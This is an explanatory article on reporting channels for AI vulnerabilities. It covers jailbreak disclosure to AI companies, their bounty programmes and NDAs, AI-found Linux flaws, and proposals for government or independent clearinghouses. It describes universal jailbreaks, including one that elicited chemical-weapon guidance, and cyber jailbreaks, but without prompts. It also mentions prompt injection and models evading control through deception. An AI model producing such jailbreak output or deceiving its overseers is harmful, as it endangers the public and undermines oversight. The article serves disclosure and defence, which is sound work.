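# Government-run secure channels for reporting AI vulnerabilities

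## What counts as an AI vulnerability and how a secure reporting channel works

A government-run secure channel for reporting AI vulnerabilities is an office, run or funded by government, that receives reports of dangerous flaws privately, passes them to whoever can fix them, and follows the repair through before the details become public. The idea responds to two problems. Outside researchers keep finding ways to get dangerous help from AI models, and many have no safe place to report what they find, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe from their own experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. AI models have also begun to find flaws in ordinary software faster than its maintainers can fix them.

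Software security has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a publicly funded group at Carnegie Mellon University, began coordinating the disclosure of software flaws, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects and ranks reports of software flaws. Advocates disagree about how much of the work a government should do. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) asked Congress to place a coordinator inside the US government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer an independent organisation that notifies AI companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time.

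### Three things that go by the same name

An AI-system flaw is a weakness in an AI model, or in a product built on one, that lets someone break its safety or security rules. The usual example is a jailbreak, an input or technique that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. A jailbreak is universal if it works across many kinds of harmful request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a recent one that got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to help with cyberattacks. Only OpenAI could fix it. Other flaws are ordinary software bugs in the code around the model, such as a faulty login check. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) distinguishes these bugs from flaws closer to the model itself, which can remain after extensive testing before release.

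How broadly to define an AI vulnerability is still unsettled. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, counted any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope defined by a model's makers. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, count any conditions that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The difference matters to a reporting office because a developer could use the first definition to rule out awkward reports by stating a narrow scope, while the second also covers unwritten rules. There is some reason to worry about narrow scopes, since *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that vendors and researchers concentrate on technical weaknesses, while most incidents involve unsafe content.

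An AI-discovered vulnerability is a weakness in ordinary software that an AI model found. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 of them in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 as high-severity. Mozilla could repair these like any other bug, since using AI to find vulnerabilities mainly changes how many reports arrive.

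A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could seriously harm public safety or national security, whether or not any safeguard has failed. O'Brien and colleagues call these "dual-use capabilities" and take their definition from a 2023 US executive order. Its examples are models that make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that automate powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control through deception. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a hypothetical company that learns during development that its new model can find and exploit weaknesses in simulated computer systems on its own. The model works as built, so there is nothing to repair, but the company can restrict access to it, and the owners of power grids or hospitals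 can use the warning to secure their systems.

One model can produce all three. Its skill at finding software flaws is a dangerous capability, a jailbreak that lets strangers use that skill is an AI-system flaw, and each bug it then finds in Firefox is an AI-discovered vulnerability. Reports of these would be most useful to a government defence agency, the AI developer and Mozilla respectively, and an office with good contacts at one may have none at the others. All three also differ from an incident, which is an event in which harm or a breach of rules has already occurred. FAS accepts that incident reports are valuable but wants capability reports to arrive before an incident happens.

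### One software flaw, from discovery to installation

Coordinated disclosure means telling the responsible party about a flaw privately, giving them time to fix it, and then publishing it. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. A Linux case from spring 2026, known as Dirty Frag, went through most of these phases and shows where the process fails.

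Dirty Frag was a pair of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim discovered them and, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), reported them privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April. Kim also sent patches to the Linux networking developers' mailing list.

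Next is triage, in which someone checks that the report is real and decides how urgent it is. This is easy when the report includes a working patch, but large numbers of machine-made reports make it hard. Anthropic, which runs a programme to find flaws in open-source software, had 37,966 candidate findings from its models by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real. Anthropic says this human checking is the step that limits the whole programme.

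The other suppliers then need to be told about the flaw. Most people get Linux from a distribution, an organisation that packages the kernel with other software, so a kernel fix protects few users until the distributions ship it. The distributions share a private mailing list for reports of such flaws, and Kim sent it the details and a working exploit on 7 May. Some people who find flaws choose not to notify the list. In a post to an Openwall mailing list on 1 May, Alexander (2026) quoted researchers at the security firm Qualys who had decided to deal only with the kernel's security team from then on, because the team and the distributions' list have very different policies. Alexander could not blame others for doing the same, but still thought that a carefully timed notice to the distributions could work well in some cases.

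Reports differed on whether Linux distributions were ready for Copy Fail, another flaw disclosed that spring. An AI tool made by the security firm Theori found it, and Theori told the kernel team on 23 March. CyberScoop reported that the major distributions had issued patches before Theori published an exploit. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* reported that patches for both Copy Fail and Dirty Frag were not yet widely available.

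While suppliers prepare fixes, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo. The embargo for Dirty Frag was set at five days. According to Kim's timeline, quoted by a user in the forum thread *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, Kim would publish the exploit early if anyone else did. An unrelated third party published details and an exploit for one of the two flaws the day the embargo began. The distributions' maintainers agreed that there was no point in waiting any longer, and Kim published everything while one of the flaws still had no patch. It is unclear how the third party got the information. Kim's patches were already on a public development list, so the source may not have been someone bound by the embargo.

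If all goes to plan, the embargo ends when the patch is ready or a deadline passes, and the supplier or coordinator publishes an advisory. The flaw usually gets a number in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) system so that everyone can refer to it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, Google's team that looks for security flaws, points out that a flaw is fixed for users only once they have installed the update. Publishing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw, which puts anyone who has not installed it in more danger than before its release. Silvanovich (2026), also writing for Project Zero, says in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI lets attackers work back from a patch to the flaw so quickly that defenders may as well assume the delay is zero.

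### Why a model is harder to repair

A patch replaces a faulty piece of code, but a language model has no such piece to replace. Training sets billions of numbers, called weights, and a jailbreak exploits the behaviour they produce together. The developer can retrain the model, which is slow and may affect other behaviour. It can add a filter, often a smaller model that screens requests and answers, which takes less time but stops only what it has learned to recognise. It can also restrict access, for instance by limiting risky features to vetted users, which leaves the flaw in place but reduces the number of people who can reach it.

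Repairs to machine-learning systems tend to be partial and expensive, according to *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a brief written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) before chatbots were in wide use. Its main example is image classifiers, which attackers can fool by adding faint noise to a picture. The winning entry in a competition to fix this weakness cut accuracy from 79 to 62 per cent and needed extra training on more than a billion images, and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. OpenAI noticed a bug that affected GPT-3 but decided that it did not justify retraining the model, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million.

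Lohn and Hoffman therefore concluded that many systems would stay vulnerable with their vendors' full knowledge. Defending against one attack could even make another easier. A defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image, for example, might make it easier for them to make a system detect a tank that is not there. They also expected flaws to differ from user to user, since many systems adapt to their owners, and judged that published attacks rarely worked well outside the laboratory. They concluded that the burden of defence would shift from vendors to users, and that disclosure should inform both. A workshop that CSET held with Stanford in July 2022 instead recommended that practitioners experiment with extending existing security processes to AI.

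Later work supports the finding about partial repairs. Cattell and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a model has no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state, and that companies often change a hosted model without letting users see which version they have. An outsider who reports a flaw may therefore be unable to tell whether the company repaired it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

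The situation has changed in other ways since 2022. Jailbreaks now work outside the laboratory. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to reports that Boko Haram trains members in them and that Russian cybercriminals have used them. Flaws also tend to affect many users, because millions of people share the same few hosted models. Longpre and colleagues stress that a single flaw can affect many companies' models at once, but the company that receives a report does not by default tell the others. Shifting responsibility towards users also looks wrong for hosted models, because customers cannot change the safeguards on a model that runs on someone else's computers, while the developer can update them for everyone at once without anyone installing anything.

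How quickly developers can repair jailbreaks is in dispute. Google has said that repairs require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two positions may be compatible, since a company could filter out a known technique within days and still spend years correcting the tendency that made it work. Published repair times would help settle the dispute, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to collect them.

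Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) note in *Building Trust* that developers ship a model's weights as a file, and that there appears to be no process for maintaining these models after release or deciding who is responsible for problems. A developer can publish a corrected file but cannot recall the old ones. People install security patches to protect themselves from attack, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has good reason to keep the version with weak safeguards. A private report about an open-weight model can therefore do little more than improve the next release and warn those who must defend against misuse.

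### What a faster channel could change

The exposure window is the time from a flaw's first discovery until the repair is installed on the systems people use. It is the sum of four delays: reaching the right party, validating the report, making the repair and installing it. A reporting channel directly affects the first two. Its operators can set deadlines to encourage a quicker repair, but other people have to write and install the patch. Much of the delay can therefore be outside the channel's control. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635 and, to its knowledge, patched 629. The last number will rise because patches take a long time to write, but most of the waiting comes after the report has arrived.

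Whether a few saved days matter depends on how soon someone else would find the same flaw. Suppose others find it at a steady average rate of r times a year. In a very short time dt, the chance that nobody finds it is 1 − r·dt. Multiplying these chances over t years gives e^(−rt), the chance that nobody finds it in that time, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − e^(−rt). The rates below are illustrative, not measured. At r = 0.15, a flaw stays private for nearly seven years on average, and at r = 2, for six months.

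| Time until repair | Chance of rediscovery at r = 0.15 | Chance of rediscovery at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | about 4% | about 39% |
| 60 days | about 2% | about 28% |
| 30 days | about 1% | about 15% |
| 14 days | under 1% | about 7% |

If a channel gets a report to the right engineer ten days sooner, cutting a 90-day window to 80, the chance of rediscovery falls by 0.4 percentage points at the low rate and by about 3.4 points at the high rate. So the case for building one is much stronger if AI has raised r.

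Two of the organisations that report the most flaws believe rediscovery has become more frequent, though neither gives a figure. Project Zero used to allow suppliers 90 days to repair a flaw and users another 30 to install the repair. Silvanovich announced in November 2026 that Project Zero would publish 90 days after the report, whether or not a repair had been released or installed, and would shorten this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 2027, and gave more frequent rediscovery as a reason. The policy allows longer for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

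The formula omits several factors. The second finder may be honest and report the flaw too. Two people who use the same AI model on the same code are likely to find the same flaws, so their searches are not independent. An attacker may also have known of the flaw before anyone reported it, in which case no channel could have kept it secret.

A channel that tells more people about a flaw creates more chances of a leak. Suppose it shortens the embargo from 90 days to 60 but adds k leaks a year to a rediscovery rate of r a year. The total risk falls only if (r + k) × 60 is less than r × 90, which means that k must be less than half of r. At r = 2, the channel could leak almost once for every year that a flaw spends under embargo and still reduce the total risk. At r = 0.15, the limit is about one leak in 13 such years. Keeping the report quiet should therefore take priority over speed when rediscovery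 is rare, but not when it is common.

The calculation is less favourable for jailbreaks, because an attacker can use any jailbreak that works, including ones no researcher has reported. If a model had 50 of them, each with r = 0.15, the chance that someone finds at least one within 90 days would be about 84 per cent, and repairing one would lower it by less than a percentage point. A report is worth much more if the developer can use it to fix the whole class of jailbreaks, which is why Google's disagreement with Barton-Cooper and Gleave matters. A dangerous capability may have no repair, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, a private report gives defenders time to prepare before the capability becomes widely known.

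### What a channel has to do

Seven functions decide whether a channel delivers any of this. They apply equally to a company's email address, a law and a national clearinghouse.

- It offers confidential intake that people can find. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know what reporting routes existed, and only three of the 12 systems in their survey allowed anonymous reports. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) adds that reporters need to stay in touch with the company while it reproduces and repairs the flaw, which a bare email address does not support.
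- It protects the people who report. Testing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use, so researchers need a safe harbour, a promise or law that shields good-faith work from lawsuits and account bans.
- Its staff can triage competently. Judging a jailbreak that yields instructions for a chemical weapon takes a chemist, and judging a flaw in the Linux kernel takes a kernel programmer.
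- It notifies every affected party, preferably at the same time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that companies and agencies subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive any report about its Llama 3.3 model.
- It sets deadlines and makes sensible exceptions to them. Suppliers warned Project Zero that overly aggressive deadlines could push minor flaws ahead of serious ones, or lead some firms to give up on meeting them.
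- The law limits what the government may do with a report. An agency that learns of an unrepaired flaw could use it for spying. Lohn and Hoffman note that Britain does not disclose flaws in software it regards as vulnerable by design, on the ground that fixing one of many brings no security benefit. The same reasoning could cover almost any AI model.
- It publishes in the end. Until then it can still leave a trail that outsiders can check later. For each finding in its ledger, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains, the company posts a cryptographic fingerprint, sometimes before the maintainer has heard of the flaw. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that Anthropic has not altered the record.

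## Reporting to the AI companies themselves

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, the company now called SpaceXAI. xAI's bug bounty programme, which paid outsiders for reporting security flaws, excluded problems with the models' behaviour and directed people to a safety email address instead. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address and attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

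Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may be one reason for such silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Companies do worry about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI, but it later retreated from that position. None of this is evidence about what happened inside xAI. Someone there may have read the report and acted on it without replying, in which case Barton-Cooper would have had no way to know whether it was safe to publish.

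### Which companies accept jailbreak reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the large developers in August 2026 and found concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades the report against a rubric that the researcher cannot see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have.

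Anthropic's top reward was $15,000 in 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), and is now $35,000, according to the company's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The Axios article also noted that Anthropic and several other companies had already promised the White House that they would make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. To earn the maximum, a participant must find a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic shares these questions only with people it has accepted. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to reveal any jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's agreement similarly covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

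These terms are a particular problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether someone who has reported a jailbreak to one company under an NDA may warn another. The agreements also prevent the researcher from telling a government, and they set no end date for this restriction.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far, in Anthropic's case, when they conclude that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak of this kind directly. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. The company's general bug bounty policy, updated in May 2026, puts jailbreaks out of scope but gives an email address for them. Anthropic also promises there to acknowledge submissions within three business days and not to sue good-faith researchers, but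 it is unclear whether either promise covers emailed jailbreaks, since the policy excludes jailbreaks. An email address alone is not much assurance, because xAI had one too.

Anthropic is more open about jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. After the US government forced it to temporarily withdraw its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks for that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can take part without an NDA, publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. The programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks.

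Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's different treatment of biological and cyber jailbreaks to outside pressure, because the company needed to show the government that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks. There may also be a safety reason. Instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous after the developer has fixed the jailbreak that produced them, while a software exploit loses much of its value once people install the patch. This would justify keeping the questions and answers secret, but not a permanent ban on mentioning that a researcher found a jailbreak and that the company fixed it.

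Google relies on the feedback tools in its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it as unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement and cannot track the complaint. A separate form lets users report illegal content, with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither tool has a place to describe the method behind a jailbreak, which an engineer would need to fix more than that one answer.

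Even where a company accepts reports, it decides how serious they are. Developers advertise that their models withstand outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate the severity of findings. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers and has personal contacts at others. In its experience, companies listen but dispute how severe findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their severity rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could still overrule the expert, but only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to publish how often it did so.

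### What 264 disclosure policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2026), of the University of Edinburgh, looked well beyond the largest developers. Their paper is titled *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* and also *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. They took 264 AI vendors from product lists compiled by the market research company Gartner. They searched for each vendor's reporting policy on bug bounty platforms, in websites' standard security-contact files and through search engines, then checked the vendor's own site. They found 168 policy documents and analysed them for elements such as scope, rewards and safe harbour.

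One study found no reporting channel at 96 vendors, or 36 per cent, not even an email address for security problems. Another 40 per cent paid bounties, 16 per cent had a formal programme without payment, and the remaining 8 per cent offered only a contact address or similar channel. Just 18 per cent mentioned AI-related flaws. Companies that make models did better than the rest, as 48 per cent mentioned AI flaws and only 8 per cent had no channel.

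The low figure for other vendors matters because many of them build products on another company's model. A researcher who finds a flaw in such a product may not know which company is responsible, or even which model the product uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that these vendors either forward reports to the model's developer or disclose which AI services they use and point researchers to the right policy.

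In the policies that did mention AI, some types of flaw were in scope much more often than others. The table shows how many times vendors placed each type in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation checks | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in a model's input) | 10 | 4 |
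| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors tend to accept flaws that hurt the company or its other customers, and to exclude output that users can make a model produce for themselves. Google gave this as a reason for rejecting jailbreaks, which it said affect only "a user's own session". That is reasonable when someone tricks a chatbot into writing an insult, but makes less sense when the answer helps someone build a weapon, because the potential victims are outside the session. Other vendors rejected reports on the grounds that the behaviour was expected, that the reporter had shown no security impact, or that the problem was hard to reproduce.

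These figures should be read with some caution. Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks, and the data run to August 2025, before Anthropic opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks. A vendor may also accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy does not mention them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code, although its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues studied companies' written policies and did not measure how long companies took to fix flaws. The survey therefore shows how many reports might have no company channel to accept them, but not how much faster a government channel would have to be.

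### Researchers' legal exposure

Researchers who test computer systems may breach a developer's terms of use and can also face liability under anti-hacking laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI, against 18 per cent of those that did not. These clauses can offer limited protection. Anthropic's clause rules out legal action by the company over research that follows its policy, but Anthropic alone decides whether the researcher acted in good faith, and the clause does not mention account bans. A company's promise also cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

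Only a change in the law could do that, and legislators have mostly not addressed it. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten frontier AI bills from seven US states. Four of the bills are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The ten bills place duties on large developers and create no new offences for researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for good-faith, authorised security research that uses a frontier model.

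That review concerns people who use AI to test other systems, so it is more relevant to AI-discovered vulnerabilities than to jailbreaks. Disclose.io, which campaigns for better disclosure policies, worries that a legal duty to plan for cyberattacks could give developers another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, and that most of the bills give them no reason to check first whether the user has permission. Disclose.io calls this an inference and acknowledges that companies refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The bills also address catastrophes. California's law, for example, applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, far beyond the risks of an ordinary security test.

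Connecticut's law comes closest to protecting researchers. It defines a cyberattack as involving access without authorisation, so a test that the system's owner has approved does not count as one. But a developer can still treat the test as misuse and block it. Disclose.io's bulletin *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the British government told the House of Lords in July 2026 that a defence under the Computer Misuse Act belonged in a national security bill it had not yet published.

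### Why companies exclude jailbreaks or keep them secret

In October 2025 Google launched a reward programme for flaws in its AI products. SecurityWeek reported that the programme excluded jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment problems, although Google encouraged researchers to report these in other ways. Google considers a reward programme the wrong format for problems with a model's content because it expects them to take a long time to fix. OpenAI has similarly argued that model safety problems are not separate bugs that it can fix directly.

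A bug bounty works well when each payment removes one bug, but a company could pay for many variations on the same jailbreak and gain little safety. Checking the reports also takes time. Anthropic said in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it had made the programme invitation-only so that it could respond quickly.

OpenAI's practice suggests a compromise, since it pays for biological jailbreaks but keeps model safety problems out of its main programme. A company can limit rewards to universal jailbreaks that unlock severe harms and ask researchers to show that their method is new. A detailed report is still worth accepting when the repair will be slow, because it can help the company filter or watch for the technique in the meantime.

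If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it, anyone can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this reason for secrecy and would let NDAs continue to cover full prompts and harmful outputs. But they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period, and to tell governments and other affected companies privately.

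They also argue that excessive secrecy can backfire. Some people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead of signing an NDA, and Anthropic has warned that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels could tempt a malicious researcher to sell a jailbreak. When OpenAI announced a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the NDA, and one with relevant interests called signing it "a lot to ask". These comments show that the terms put some people off, but they are weak evidence of how many capable researchers stay away.

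If the developer has blocked only one version of a technique, even a general description of it may help someone find another version that works. The waiting period would therefore need to depend on whether the fix also blocks variations, and ideally someone other than the developer would test that before publication.

### What governments advise companies to do

In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) addressed jailbreaks in a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*. They called jailbreaks "safeguard bypasses" and set out principles for bounty and disclosure programmes. AISI drew on its experience of judging a public contest in which people attacked AI agents. Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the agencies wanted developers to have mature security and disclosure processes before inviting reports, because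 developers without these might mishandle the reports.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, a developer should also define the scope clearly, address known weaknesses before launch, and make each report easy to track and reproduce. The British agencies warned that triage could be expensive and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They left several difficult questions for further research, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, how to handle attacks that work across companies, and how public a programme should be. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give firm answers to all except the first, but the agencies had not endorsed any of them.

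In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain gave more demanding advice about ordinary software. In their joint guide, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), they tell suppliers to avoid blanket NDAs and to open their programmes to the public. Suppliers should acknowledge reports within a set time, such as two or three business days, and consider accepting anonymous ones. The agencies also recommend keeping reports out of customer support channels, where staff may overlook them or reveal them by accident.

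The guide's sample wording for a safe harbour goes further than Anthropic's. The supplier promises to treat good-faith research as authorised, and to make that authorisation known if someone else takes legal action against the researcher. This could help in court, but the guide does not change any anti-hacking law.

The bounty programmes for biological jailbreaks fall short of this advice on NDAs and public access, and Google's feedback buttons resemble the customer support channels that the agencies warn about. But the guide never mentions AI. It defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in software, hardware or configuration, and a company could argue that a jailbreak doesn't fit that definition. The guide is also voluntary, so an AI company could follow every recommendation for bugs in its website and ignore the guide for jailbreaks without breaking any rule.

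### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not think better company programmes will be enough in the longer term. They propose an independent organisation that would verify reporters' identities and accept jailbreaks all year round. It would grade the jailbreaks against a common rubric written with input from the companies, and outside specialists would check whether apparently dangerous answers really were. The organisation would then notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the reporter publish and would pay them a company-funded bounty. It would also publish statistics on how often each model was broken and how long fixes took.

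They argue mostly for independence from the companies. With an independent clearinghouse, a developer could no longer suppress a report, assess its own failures or withhold a jailbreak from competitors whose models have the same weakness. They say much less about why a government should not run the clearinghouse, and CERT/CC, which they cite as a precedent, relies on public money.

One reason to keep reporting outside government is trust. A researcher may not want to give a foreign state a working method for getting weapons advice, and a company may be reluctant to share flaws with a government that can restrict its products. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, which followed a report of a narrow cyber jailbreak, gives companies reason to worry. An intelligence agency might also prefer that a jailbreak it finds useful go unfixed.

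The proposal only partly avoids these problems, because the clearinghouse would notify governments at the same time as the companies. If the notice contained the full method, an agency could misuse it as easily as if a researcher had sent it directly. The clearinghouse could instead tell governments which models were affected and how serious the problem was, and withhold the working prompts until the companies had fixed it. But government experts would then find it harder to check the grading, and for some weapons they may be the best people to check it, since the relevant knowledge can be secret.

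CISA and its partners also associate the risk of a leak with large embargoes. A leak would be especially serious for a clearinghouse that held unrepaired universal jailbreaks for every leading model, because a single break-in could expose them all. Any central body would have this problem. A government might defend the collection better, but a foreign intelligence service might also try harder to steal it.

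A private body would find it harder to secure independent funding and get companies to take part. If the companies pay for the bounties and help write the rubric, they will have some influence over an organisation that is supposed to judge them. They could also decline to join. Fear of liability may discourage a company from answering an email, and it could make the company even less willing to let an outsider keep a dated record of every flaw it knew about. A voluntary clearinghouse would then work best with companies that already take reports seriously.

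In the xAI case, a clearinghouse could have confirmed Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, tried it on other companies' models, alerted a government and eventually made public that xAI had not responded, but it could not have made xAI repair the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hope that the clearinghouse would give regulators a basis for mandatory repair deadlines, so even their independent organisation would need a government to deal with a company that ignored it.

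## The 2024 proposal for a government clearinghouse on dangerous AI capabilities

In June 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a clearinghouse inside the US government to deal with dangerous AI capabilities. They published the plan through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, after interviewing 66 experts from governments, AI companies and research organisations. They note that the plan covers only American companies, laws and agencies. FAS turned it into a shorter request to Congress. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed two years later would instead stand outside government and deal with jailbreaks.

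### Earlier calls for private reporting

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI, asked whether the field needed its own procedures for reporting vulnerabilities in confidence. An appendix asked whom a researcher should notify, how long they should wait before publishing, and what it would mean to patch an AI system. It also asked whether governments or charities might pay bounties where a vendor would not, and whether people should presume that all AI systems are vulnerable, which could make private disclosure unnecessary. The contributors left these questions open, but they could imagine institutions that held back a risky research result until safety measures existed, while its discoverers kept the credit for being first. This suggestion came closest to the 2024 plan, because such a result might be a capability that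 works as intended rather than a flaw.

In September 2023 Britain's Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had done so by 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. That day the government also published its own non-binding suggestions in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. It suggested that companies set up a way for outsiders to report jailbreaks and other flaws, set up a way to pass those reports to government authorities, and give the authorities the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. It warned that public reporting might be unjustified if a flaw would take very long to fix or could not be fixed.

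Anthropic's reply on this point, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, described a narrower arrangement in which AI developers would tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Anthropic was already trying this out with other companies. It promised to share what it learned about the process with governments, but did not promise to send them the findings themselves.

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US President, called for a government-sponsored AI Lead Rapid Response Team in *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023). The Commerce Department would lead the sponsorship. The team would record vulnerabilities, test models and coordinate responses, and handle both public and classified work. The committee modelled it on CERT/CC, which the Pentagon's research agency had placed inside an existing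 research centre and had running within months. The proposed team's remit was very wide, ranging from deepfake videos to biological threats and the stability of financial markets. O'Brien and colleagues later objected to a similarly broad proposal from a group of senators, because they feared that a team handling every kind of AI risk would receive too many reports to spot the urgent ones quickly.

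Days after the committee's call, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. The reports went to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), best known for administering export controls. O'Brien and colleagues could build on this reporting duty, but they thought it was weak. It relied on a part of the Defense Production Act that governments had used for limited surveys of the defence industry, and a court might not accept that part as the basis for permanent reporting. BIS also lacked the resources to pass reports around the government on the scale they wanted.

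### Who would report, and to whom

The plan would let anyone who discovered a dangerous capability report it, including a company's own testers and contractors, independent researchers and government evaluators. Congress would require reports only from the developers of advanced models. FAS suggested applying this duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which would have covered a handful of companies at the time. Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, because a specialised tool for designing proteins could be dangerous with far less of it. Executive Order 14110 had therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. FAS proposed no separate threshold for such models, but it wanted officials to be able to lower the main one if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous.

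A report would identify the model, give the results of every test for dangerous capabilities, state how much computing power went into training and where, and describe the company's safeguards and emergency plans. O'Brien and colleagues left out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, since a thief could use these to build a competing system. They based the list partly on *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), which noted that the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harm but did not track anticipated risks or near-misses. Companies that failed to report, or reported inaccurately, would face sanctions.

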